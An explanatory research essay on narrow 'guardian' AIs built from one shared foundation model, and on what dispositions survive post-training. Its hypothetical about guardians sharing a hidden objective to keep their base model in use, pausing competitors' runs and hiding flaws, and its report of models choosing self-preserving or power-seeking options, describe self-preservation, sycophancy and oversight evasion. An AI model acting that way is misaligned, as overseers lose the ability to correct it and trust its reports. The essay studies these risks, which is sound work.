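# Shared foundation models as a hidden common objective among narrow guardian AIs

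## What are narrow guardian AIs, and why does it matter what they are built from?

A narrow guardian AI is an AI system with authority to prevent one kind of catastrophe and no authority over anything else. One guardian might block orders for dangerous DNA, and another might cut intruders off from a power grid. A guardian's mandate is the task and limits its designers give it, including whatever its training rewards. The idea comes from a long discussion about how to use very capable AI for protection without giving general power to one machine. Nobody has built such guardians, but AI companies already make specialised systems by adapting a few large general-purpose models. Guardians adapted from the same model might have a good deal in common that isn't part of any of their mandates.

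### One protector or several

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted very capable AIs partly by how much they do unprompted. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, defines an oracle as an AI that only answers questions, a genie as one that carries out a command and then waits for the next, and a sovereign as one that acts on its own in the world, in pursuit of objectives that may be long-range. The definition of a sovereign would cover even an AI that did an ordinary office job without waiting for orders. It would also cover most guardians, since a system that has to stop an attack in progress can't wait for a command each time.

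Early proposals gave the whole job of protection to one system. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, described a "Sysop Scenario", in which a benevolent superintelligence becomes the underlying operating system of the Solar System. It intervenes only when someone tries to harm someone else, by making the harmful action fail. Yudkowsky argued for a single sysop by pointing to the dangers of having many independent AIs. If each advanced AI founded its own community under its own rules, most would go well, but with enough communities, one would eventually take over every undefended neighbour or torture its inhabitants behind defences that no outsider could break. A single underlying operating system would prevent both. Yudkowsky held this as a prediction, open to correction. *Creating Friendly AI* allows that if relying on one system really is unsafe, that is a reason to have several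 independent civilisations.

Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, imagined a less godlike guardian, a mildly superhuman "AI nanny" with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. It would restrain dangerous technology while humanity decided what kind of future it wanted, and would hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

The standard worry about any such protector is that it widens its own remit, and the nanny's goals show how easily that could happen. One goal is to help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity. Another is to stop anyone from developing a technology that might keep it from achieving its other goals. Together, these goals set no obvious limit on which technologies the nanny would have reason to block, since many could get in the way of abolishing scarcity, and so could any tool for switching the nanny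 off.

Goertzel addressed one form of this worry, that the AI will turn greedy. Goertzel argued that power corrupts because of human psychology, and that a system designed to pursue certain goals has no automatic inclination to replace them with selfish ones. Even so, an AI's remit can widen without greed, because pursuing its goals exactly as written may require more control than anyone intended. Goertzel conceded that nobody can specify the goals precisely. As a safeguard, Goertzel proposed giving the AI another goal, to stay open to the suggestion that it is misreading the others, but admitted that it might misread that one too.

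Competition also pushes makers toward a broad mandate. Suppose, as dynomight does in *The second system problem*, that whatever makes a guardian safe also makes it slower or less capable. It will then lose to any AI built without those restrictions. Its makers can order it to stop everyone else from building new AIs "by whatever means necessary", or they can hope that its head start lasts or that safety turns out not to reduce its speed or capability. Only the order is within their control, and it is about as broad a mandate as anyone could write. The reference entry *Nanny AI* includes a separate objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who suggested that making a nanny AI safe would require solving most of the problems of making a fully benevolent superintelligence, the task the nanny was meant to postpone.

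One response is to use several AIs instead of a single protector. *Preventing the apocalypse with power distribution theory*, a forum post, outlines a system of highly capable AIs that audit one another and must agree before taking significant actions, modeled on a constitutional separation of powers. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues more broadly for task-focused AI services in place of one general agent. Narrow guardians divide the work by subject. A guardian that screens DNA orders needs no robots or access to the power grid, so it has less power to abuse. If it goes wrong, the others can still function, and if it exceeds its mandate, it encounters systems that have no reason to help it.

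All of that assumes that guardians with separate mandates are separate agents. The forum post adds further separation by using AIs from different organisations, with different architectures and training pipelines. Guardians that differ only in their mandates meet none of those conditions. Each is a trained model that learned most of what it knows before anyone gave it a mandate.

A running example makes this concrete. Suppose there are three guardians:

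- The DNA guardian screens orders sent to companies that synthesise DNA, and can hold or refuse an order that might help someone make a pathogen.
- The network guardian watches the computer networks of utilities and hospitals for intrusions, and can disconnect a machine.
- The training guardian watches data centres for AI training runs that exceed agreed limits, and can pause a run.

None of them can do another's job. One developer made all three, starting from one base model.

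### How one model becomes three guardians

A modern language model is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Pretraining sets those numbers. The developer feeds the model an enormous body of text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce

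$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

which is small when the model gave high probability to the tokens that actually came next. The result is a base model, also called a foundation model. It has picked up grammar, facts, programming and a great many human attitudes, because all of these help to predict text. It has no particular job.

Post-training covers everything the developer does to the model after that. The simplest kind is fine-tuning on examples: the developer collects good answers, say a few thousand DNA orders with an expert's verdict on each, and continues training on those. Reinforcement learning works from scores instead of model answers. The model produces a response, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores it, and the algorithm shifts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Many recipes maximise something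 of the form

$$\mathbb{E}[r(y)] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $r(y)$ is the score of response $y$, and the second term is a penalty that grows as the new model's response probabilities $\pi_\theta$ move away from those of the model it started as, $\pi_0$. The constant $\beta$ sets how heavy the penalty is. Developers include the penalty to stop the model from wrecking its general abilities in pursuit of a high score. In the example it also has a side effect, since it pulls all three guardians back towards the same starting point.

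Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another. If the network guardian proved too slow and expensive, the developer could have it label millions of network logs and then train a smaller model to reproduce the labels. The smaller model might have a different design and share no weights with the guardian, but it would have learned from the guardian's labels. It therefore belongs to the same lineage, which is the chain of models from which a system's weights or training data descend.

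The main reason to expect guardians to share a base model is cost. Pretraining a leading model takes computing resources on the scale of national infrastructure (prue, 2025, *AI in Government*), and only a few well-funded organisations can pay for it. Fine-tuning costs far less, so a government that wanted three guardians would have to choose deliberately to pay for three base models instead of one.

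### What guardians can share, and what might follow

Weights are the most direct thing guardians can share. Before post-training begins, the DNA guardian and the training guardian have identical weights, and every later difference between them comes from changes to those weights.

Guardians can also share a developer without sharing weights. A company that trained a separate base model for each guardian would probably still use the same graders, written rules for good behaviour and staff. These shared choices can produce traits that nobody wanted. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o became excessively agreeable, which OpenAI attributed to changes in its reward signal, including newly added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. OpenAI had no specific test that would have caught the problem before release. As prue argues, an official who relied on such a model would slowly get less advice and more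 approval. If OpenAI had used the same reward signal to train three guardians, all three could have become excessively agreeable at the same time.

Leading models from rival companies mostly use variants of one architecture, the transformer, and learn from overlapping collections of internet text. The techniques for tuning them have also converged. Guardians bought from different suppliers may therefore be less independent than they appear.

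What might follow from all this sharing comes in grades, which need different evidence.

The mildest problem is that guardians built from the same base model make the same mistakes. If that model was trained on little text in some language, it may process the language poorly. A customer's paperwork for a DNA order, a phishing email and the logs of a training run could then all get past the guardians if they were in that language. Researchers can count shared mistakes by giving several models the same test.

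Guardians could also share dispositions, which are stable tendencies to act one way across situations, whether or not anyone intended them. Suppose all three guardians tend to give way when a message confidently claims to come from a supervisor. Detecting this takes evidence from many different situations, not a single test question, and it isn't a gap in knowledge. Someone who discovers it in one guardian has learned what to try on the other two.

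The most serious possibility is that the guardians have a common objective, meaning a goal or preference that several of them pursue although no mandate states it. Suppose all three favour outcomes in which their base model stays in use. The training guardian would be quick to pause runs that would produce a competitor, and the network guardian would be slow to report a flaw that might lead to the model's withdrawal. They would not need to communicate, because each would be acting on the same preference in its own domain. Showing that they have a common objective would require evidence that they keep steering towards the same outcome when circumstances change and when doing so makes them worse at fulfilling their own mandates. This is a much stronger claim than that they behave alike or get the same questions wrong, and evidence for those weaker claims does not establish it.

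### Where the idea of monoculture comes from

The worry about shared models is called monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single variety of a crop, which can let one disease destroy a region's whole harvest. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that sharing an algorithm can do harm even when nothing breaks. In its model, firms hire from one pool of applicants, and each firm ranks them either by its own judgement or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate than any one firm's judgement. The firms can still make worse hires overall when they all use the algorithm, because a second firm using it repeats the first firm's errors instead of adding the new information that an independent ranking would provide.

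Rishi Bommasani and colleagues extended the idea from whole algorithms to their components in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022). Their component-sharing hypothesis is that decision-makers who share components, such as training data or a foundation model, will produce more uniform outcomes. They were concerned with the people subject to those decisions. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) gives an example in which every voice assistant on the market uses the same algorithm, so a person whose way of speaking it fails to recognize cannot use speech recognition at all.

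With guardians, the danger is instead in what every system lets through. Guardians also judge different things, whereas hiring firms all judge the same applicants. No DNA order reaches the network guardian, so a shared error about one gene sequence does no harm outside the DNA guardian's work. Failures that affect many tasks are more worrying, such as the susceptibility to messages from supposed supervisors, but the early evidence on those was less clear. Bommasani and colleagues found that sharing training data reliably made outcomes more uniform. Their tests of sharing a foundation model across different tasks gave mixed results, which depended heavily on how they had adapted the model.

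*Scaling Sameness*, from Australia's Gradient Institute, extends the argument to teams of AI agents, which are closer to the guardians' situation. The institute lists "monoculture collapse" among six ways such teams can fail. Organisations have several agents check a piece of work because agreement between independent reviewers is good evidence that the work is correct. But if the agents come from one foundation model, or from models with similar data and training, a single misleading input can fool all of them at once. The human supervisor then sees the same confident, unanimous agreement as when the work is correct. This concern was largely theoretical when the institute first described it in mid-2025, but researchers have since found that different models' errors do correlate. It applies most directly to guardians that audit one another. If the training guardian approves all of the network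 guardian's decisions, that may mean only that the two have the same blind spot.

### The nearest present case

The closest thing to a shared guardian in 2026 is in cyber-defence. In April the AI company Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, then an unreleased model, to find weaknesses in important software before attackers do. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update reports that by late May about 50 partners had used that one model to find more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. In June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026)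 estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. In October Anthropic (2026) launched a further programme that brings its models and engineers to the defenders of power grids, water systems and transport networks. *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike, Hitachi and nine others joined.

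These programmes fall well short of guardianship, because people at each organisation decide what to do with the model's findings and the work covers only one kind of threat. The partners also don't depend on Anthropic for everything. Google, for example, builds leading models of its own. But much critical infrastructure now relies on one developer for the same protective work, and an episode in June showed the risk of that reliance.

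On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company had to abruptly disable both models for every customer to comply. Mythos 5 was available only to Glasswing partners, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), so all of those defenders lost the newest model at once. About two weeks later the government cleared Mythos 5 to return to trusted cyber-defenders (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). Access to Fable 5 began to return on 1 July, after officials lifted the controls on both models (Stanciuc,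 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

Engineers would call the order a common cause, meaning one event that makes several systems fail together. Three guardians built on Fable 5 would all have stopped working that evening, whatever their mandates. Anthropic's other models kept running because the order covered only two models, not the whole company. This kind of shared failure is easy to notice, since everyone could see that the models were gone, and it is no evidence that the models share hidden dispositions or goals.

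## What does a model keep from its base model when it is trained for a narrow job?

The training objective in the previous section rewards good responses and penalises a model for moving away from its starting point. Its exact solution shows where a base model's habits should survive in a guardian and where the mandate should override them. Experiments on present models partly match this solution, but they also reveal dispositions that are hardly predictable from the base model.

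### The base model's term in the objective

Take one input $x$, such as a DNA order with its paperwork, and let $y$ be any response the model could give. Papers differ on where they put the constant $\beta$. From here on the weight of the penalty is $1/\beta$, so a large $\beta$ means a light penalty, the reverse of the earlier formula. Training looks for the response probabilities $\pi$ that maximise

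$$\sum_y \pi(y|x)\,r(x,y) \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_y \pi(y|x)\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)}.$$

Multiplying everything by $\beta$ doesn't change which $\pi$ comes out on top, and it turns the expression into

$$\sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\big[\beta\, r(x,y) + \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y|x) - \log \pi(y|x)\big].$$

Now define a new distribution,

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)\,\exp\big(\beta\, r(x,y)\big),$$

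where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The first two terms in the square brackets equal $\log \pi^* + \log Z$, so the whole expression is $\log Z(x) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. $Z$ does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ are identical. The best possible $\pi$ is therefore $\pi^*$.

The square brackets are what matter for guardians. The designer of a mandate chooses $r$, but training pushes up $\beta r + \log \pi_{\text{base}}$, and the second part is the same function for every guardian built on that base model. (The last term in the brackets only rewards spreading probability over many responses.)

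Physicists know this solution as the Boltzmann distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it through control theory in the 2000s, before language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the base model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the solution is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or from an automatic check of correctness.

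For any two responses $a$ and $b$, $Z$ cancels and leaves a simple rule, which GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use to work out what training will favour:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a|x)}{\pi^*(b|x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(a|x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(b|x)} + \beta\,\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big).$$

Suppose the base model is four times as likely to act on a suspicious order without asking as to refer it to a human. The DNA guardian's mandate rewards correct verdicts and gives both actions the same reward. The last term is then zero, so the odds stay at 4 to 1 and the guardian acts without asking 80% of the time. A guardian with the same mandate but a base model that favors referral 4 to 1 would do so 20% of the time.

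If the mandate instead takes one point off for acting unasked, then with $\beta = 1$ the odds that the guardian acts unasked fall to $4e^{-1}$, or about 1.5 to 1. With a three-point penalty, it acts unasked in about 17% of cases. The table gives this share for several reward gaps and penalties.

| Reward gap against acting unasked | $\beta = 1$ (heavy penalty) | $\beta = 10$ | $\beta = 1{,}000$ (light penalty) |
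|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 78% | 60% | under 0.01% |
| 1 | 60% | 0.02% | under 0.01% |
| 3 | 17% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The right-hand column is the realistic one. GX-Chen and colleagues describe a penalty weight of 0.001 as common, and at that setting a reward gap of 0.1 makes one response more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as another that the starting model rated equally likely. So under typical settings, the base model has almost no influence on the choice between actions that the mandate scores even slightly differently. When the mandate scores two actions equally, the base model alone determines their relative odds, and lowering the penalty weight doesn't change them. In GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, the trained model never favoured a correct answer that its starting model had rated less likely than another equally correct one.

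To change the top row, a developer has to write a reward that distinguishes the two actions, which requires thinking of the question first. Even then, some of the habit remains. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with the penalty in place, the best solution keeps some probability on every response that had any under the starting model.

The odds in the formula apply to a given input, and the DNA guardian and the network guardian never receive the same inputs. Sharing a base model gives them a shared disposition only if the base model has the same bias on DNA orders as on network alerts, and the algebra can't show whether it does.

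### When the formula fails

Without a penalty, the $\log \pi_{\text{base}}$ term drops out of the objective. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) shows that any way of dividing probability among the correct responses then scores equally well, including putting all of it on one. The objective therefore no longer fixes the guardian's odds of acting unasked at 80% or any other value. In practice the odds are likely to become lopsided, because maximising average reward itself pushes a model towards a few outcomes and a penalty only opposes that effect, according to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

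A light penalty can also fail because the solution assumes that the model can represent any distribution, which real networks can't. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that when a network can't represent $\pi^*$ and the penalty is light, training will settle on a narrow set of valid responses and lose the base model's variety. The popular algorithms also maximise stand-ins for the objective, so they would miss the exact solution even with a network that could represent it.

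In long training runs, developers may reset the reference model to the best model so far, as *ARMOR* (2026) does in its experiments. The penalty then keeps the model near a recent version of itself instead of the base model. If each round reaches its optimum under the same reward, the result after $k$ rounds is proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}\exp(k\beta r)$, so the reward counts $k$ times and the base model once. Resets therefore make lower-reward actions less and less likely relative to higher-reward ones, but in this ideal case they don't change the odds between equally rewarded actions.

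Fine-tuning on examples minimises the mismatch between the model and the examples, and the base model is not part of that objective (*Retaining by Doing*, 2025). The base model matters only as the starting point and for whatever the examples leave open.

A guardian trained by reinforcement learning can stay close to its base model even without a penalty for moving away from it. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with a pass-or-fail reward and no such penalty. As its accuracy on the new task rose, its scores on unrelated benchmarks barely moved. Fine-tuning on examples reached similar accuracy but lowered those scores much more. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own responses, so it can only reweight things the model already does. Among the many ways to pass the test, it tends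 to find one close to the base model. In a small image-recognition version of the experiment, distance from the base model on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of the training method.

That study measured abilities such as coding and general knowledge, which a model could keep while its values changed. The formula also treats the reward as coming from outside the base model, which is often untrue.

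### Graders inherit too

Much reinforcement learning relies on a reward model, a language model that developers fine-tune on human comparisons of responses so that it can score new ones. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied what reward models keep from their base models. They took ten leading reward models from a public leaderboard, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma.

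They ask a question with a one-word answer and have the reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the reply. In earlier work, several of the same researchers had asked what the greatest thing ever is. A reward model built on Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while one built on Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Across the ten models, the choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variance in how much their token rankings differed.

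To test whether the result depended on the wording of one question, Christian and colleagues wrote 54 versions, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They used word lists from psychology for two broad kinds of value. Agency covers individual achievement ("success", "ability") and communion covers relationships ("friends", "family"). The Llama graders ranked agency words higher than the Gemma graders did, and the Gemma graders ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, as expected if the scores reflect values and not just a tendency to score certain words highly. The differences were 0.40–0.43 standard deviations, conventionally a medium effect, and two bell curves that far apart still overlap by more than four-fifths. The contrast is sharper at the top of the rankings, where reinforcement learning has most of its effect. On average, the ten highest-scoring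 tokens included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama.

The same split already appeared in the probabilities that the chat versions of Llama and Gemma gave to these words, and in those of the pretrained versions, before any post-training. Christian and colleagues then used such probabilities to infer a reward. If training multiplies the old probabilities by $\exp(\beta r)$, the log-ratio of any two models' probabilities can serve as the reward that would turn one into the other. They weighted this ratio so that tokens neither model would ever produce didn't dominate it. Of some 85,000 tokens, the reward that turns a small Gemma into a small Llama is highest for "Freedom" and second lowest for "Love", just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models,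 from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

Preference data can shrink the difference. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from both families with identical data and settings. On a set of 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed over the first third of training and then stayed about the same. On a second dataset, the gap between the two families closed after roughly 100,000 comparisons. That was not enough for a third family, Alibaba's Qwen, whose reward model remained different from the Llama one throughout. Another team's pair of reward models still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because that team's method deliberately preserves part of the original model.

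These results measure abstract values through scores for single words. A grader's higher score for "Freedom" is only indirect evidence of whether a guardian would disconnect a hospital computer. Still, the results undercut the assumption that a mandate is neutral on whatever its author left out. If a developer builds the grader from the same base model as the guardians, $\log \pi_{\text{base}}$ enters once through the penalty and again, in diluted form, through $r$. Two actions that the mandate's author considered equal would then get slightly different scores, and when the penalty is light, that difference determines which action the guardian chooses.

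### Dispositions from before post-training

Llama and Gemma differ in nearly everything, so comparing them can't show what in pretraining made the difference. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained two more on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

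The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two options each, one of which served the AI's own power or survival. In a typical scenario, the AI chooses whether its successor will be loyal to the developers' goals or to the current AI's goals. The table shows how often each base model picked the self-serving option.

| Pretraining text | Scenarios matched by synthetic documents | Scenarios with no matching documents |
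|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same post-training, which consisted of fine-tuning on about two million conversations and then training on 270,000 preference pairs. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary text still chose badly in 34% of the matched scenarios, compared with 9% for the model pretrained on good examples. A difference from pretraining therefore survived a fairly standard post-training recipe. It concerned self-preservation and deception, which are much more worrying in a guardian than a preference for certain words.

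The model trained on extra stories of bad behaviour complicates this result, because after post-training it did better than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in later training. A worse base model did not yield a worse final model, so knowing a guardian's base model is not enough to predict its dispositions. The experiment also left out reinforcement learning, and its safety examples mostly dealt with misuse by people, such as requests for dangerous information. Post-training aimed at self-preservation might have closed more of the gap.

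How much a model keeps from its base model also depends on the job it is trained for. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had received extra training, before any post-training, on 3,000 synthetic documents expressing compassion for animals. They fine-tuned one copy on coding examples and another on general helpfulness examples, then tested all three models on moral reasoning about animals. On the English questions, the starting model scored 60.2%, the coding copy 65.2% and the helpfulness copy 35.7%. The difference between the starting model and the coding copy was not statistically significant. Although all the fine-tuning was in English, the coding copy also scored higher than the helpfulness copy in other languages, at 48.6% compared with 22.9%.

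Reinforcement learning did more damage with fewer examples. The coding version dropped to 30.3% and the helpfulness version to 15.4%, although both runs had a penalty weight of 0.1. This does not necessarily contradict *RL's Razor*, because the rewards were of different kinds. A pass-or-fail check on a sum gives every correct answer the same reward, whatever its style. Seawell and colleagues used reward models, which score the whole response and may well give a lower score for an unrequested remark about animal suffering. The penalty protects a disposition from drift but gives little protection against a reward that opposes it, since at a weight of 0.1 a reward gap of only 0.14 can cancel odds of 4 to 1.

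The study is small, covering one base model and one narrow value. Its two reinforcement-learning runs differed in their reward models as well as their training subjects. The helpfulness examples were of poor quality and may have made the model worse in general, since it also did badly on control questions. Still, the findings suggest a problem for narrow guardians, whose technical mandate might be expected to leave less room for inherited values. If the result holds up, technical training leaves those values largely intact because it doesn't address them, and the training guardian, which reads logs all day, would keep more of its base model's values than a chatbot does.

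### Siblings that give way on different questions

The strongest evidence against inheritance concerns sycophancy, the tendency to give way to a user who offers an opinion but no new evidence. This resembles the earlier example of guardians that yield to a message from a supposed supervisor. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) tracks sycophancy through 741 saved versions of models from 30 lineages, from early pretraining to release.

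In each trial, the model reads a short first-person story and has to call the narrator's action wrong or acceptable. In one story, the narrator bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers write the model's first verdict themselves so that every version starts from the same answer. The user then disagrees, expresses doubt or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict. Yielding is the increase in the chance that the model abandons its first verdict when the user disagrees or expresses doubt, compared with when the user makes a neutral remark.

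Huang and Cai distinguish how much a model yields to opposing opinions on average from which questions it yields on. The average tendency is usually present before post-training. An opposing opinion made the base version of OLMo-3 7B, an open model, 54 percentage points more likely to change its verdict. Across 29 lineages, this effect typically changed by 11 points between the base and released models, rising in some and falling in others. There are exceptions, such as the Swiss model Apertus, which yielded little until it was fine-tuned. But it seems that guardians built on the same base model could easily share a general readiness to yield.

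The base model was a poor guide to which particular questions a released model would yield on. Huang and Cai used several earlier or related models, one at a time, to predict where each released model would yield most. After allowing for verdicts that change even without pressure, they measured how much of the remaining error each source removed. For six released models with siblings from the same base, the model's own checkpoint from the preference-training stage removed 85–98%, the best sibling at most 44%, and the base model at most 15%. Siblings canKdiffer widely on a single question. In the peanut story, an opposing opinion raised the chance that Hermes-3 would change its verdict from 12% to 94%, but raised it only from 49% to 60% for Meta's own chat model, which comes from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama base.

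A message that fools the DNA guardian may therefore well fail on the network guardian, but the protection is only partial. Huang and Cai listed the fifth of questions on which one 70-billion-parameter model was most sensitive to pressure. Half of a sibling model's corresponding list matched, compared with about a fifth for a random list. Some of this overlap may be ordinary shared uncertainty, because the comparison does not allow for verdicts that change without pressure. The base model's internal activations also held some information about the released model's weak spots that its behaviour did not reveal, which bears on whether auditors could trace a model's lineage from its internal activations.

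Five versions of OLMo-3 are the exception in this study, and they fit the formula well. They went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with no fine-tuning on examples in between. For these, the base model removed between 33% and 94% of the error. The versions trained on mathematics and code were at the top of that range, and the one trained to follow instructions was at the bottom. As in the compassion study, which looked at a different disposition and base model, training on a technical subject left the inherited pattern mostly in place, while training on how to respond to people rewrote it.

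Each test had 240 short English questions, each with two possible answers, and all the models were open and had at most 70 billion parameters. Huang and Cai could identify the stage at which a pattern formed, but not what in that stage caused it.

### What post-training sets

A model's political and moral opinions come mostly from post-training. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen base models separately on two popular sets of examples, neither assembled to teach opinions, and tracked their stances on 11 topics, including abortion and immigration. The two sets changed the same model's stances in different ways. On immigration, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model tuned on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, became 38 percentage points more likely to give a neutral answer, with most of the change in the first tenth of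 training. When tuned on Alpaca, a synthetic set, it hardly became more neutral and shifted 15 points towards support. Each shift matched the examples, which were 72% neutral in WildChat and 67% supportive in Alpaca.

The next stage, training on preferences between pairs of responses, barely changed these stances. Bhatia and colleagues found that this was because the better and worse responses in the usual datasets differ in style and length but seldom in opinion. The reward gap on opinions in the formula is therefore close to zero, so the starting odds stay almost the same. When the researchers built pairs that did disagree, direct preference optimization moved the model up to 53 points towards support. Standard reinforcement learning with a penalty still hardly moved it, though reducing the penalty moved it further.

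This fits the formula, except that $\pi_{\text{base}}$ should stand for whatever checkpoint reinforcement learning started from. Here, as is usual, that was a version that had already been fine-tuned, and the penalty kept the model close to it. How much the three guardians have in common therefore depends largely on when their training diverges. If the developer first makes one general assistant and then trains all three guardians from it, they will share the opinions in its fine-tuning examples as well as the habits of its base model. If the developer instead fine-tunes each guardian on its own examples from the start, their opinions may have little in common.

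Models that share a fine-tuning stage can still differ in their details. Huang and Cai examined a pair of OLMo-3 siblings that descended from the same fine-tuned checkpoint. They found that using the checkpoints along one sibling's training route to predict where the other would yield reduced the prediction error by at most 23%.

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) directly compared the influence of the base model with that of the sequence of training methods. The researchers tested three base models, five sequences and eleven mixtures of survey answers from two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, ranging from all one group's opinions to all the other's. On questions the training had covered, every combination exaggerated the imbalance in its data. The degree of exaggeration depended more on the sequence of methods than on the base model.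 The comparison somewhat favors the training methods, because the training targeted the same opinions the researchers then measured. The result shows that developers can set opinions they think to train, but it has no bearing on opinions nobody trained.

Liu and colleagues also tried to remove a preference they had installed. A second round of fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture of opinions returned the model to neutral, however strong its first preference had been. Direct preference optimization on an even mixture changed the preference little, and a model with an extreme preference became neutral only when a clear majority of the opinions opposed it. For some strongly partisan models, no mixture restored balance when the training sequence included reinforcement learning. So a guardian's early training can be easy or nearly impossible to undo, depending on which training method comes last.

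Removing a preference from a model's answers may not remove its effects. In one test, researchers took models that gave Democratic-leaning answers after two stages of training and told them to disregard earlier instructions and give the Republican majority's answer. Models that had leaned Democratic since the first stage switched on 14% of questions, models that had started out neutral switched on 39%, and models that had started out Republican switched on only 2%. But when the researchers scaled back the weight changes from the last stage of training, the models that had started out Republican reverted on 59% of questions, compared with 1% for those that had been Democratic all along. Two guardians could therefore get the same score on a test of their opinions and still shift in different directions after a later round of training.

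## Do different models from one developer share dispositions?

Even if a developer trained a separate base model for each guardian, all three could still pick up the same habits from the developer's data, graders and written specification of good behaviour. Several researchers have compared finished models from the same company and found that how alike they are depends a great deal on the company.

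A habit can pass from one of a developer's models to the next, as happened at OpenAI. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in unrelated answers. The source was a reward signal for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. The signal happened to favour responses with creatures in them. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The habit also spread to other personalities. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* quotes OpenAI's explanation that later training can spread a rewarded habit, especially if developers reuse the outputs as training data. When OpenAI found the cause, GPT-5.5 was already in training. It never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*.

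OpenAI's employees noticed the goblins immediately, but a slight tendency to trust official-sounding messages could spread in the same way and would be much harder to spot.

### Cooperation in games

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 standard games from economics. Ten test cooperation. In the best known of these, the prisoner's dilemma, two players earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing. In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does. The models knew the rules, the number of rounds (usually ten) and every earlier move, and chose between neutral letters instead of the words "cooperate" and "defect".

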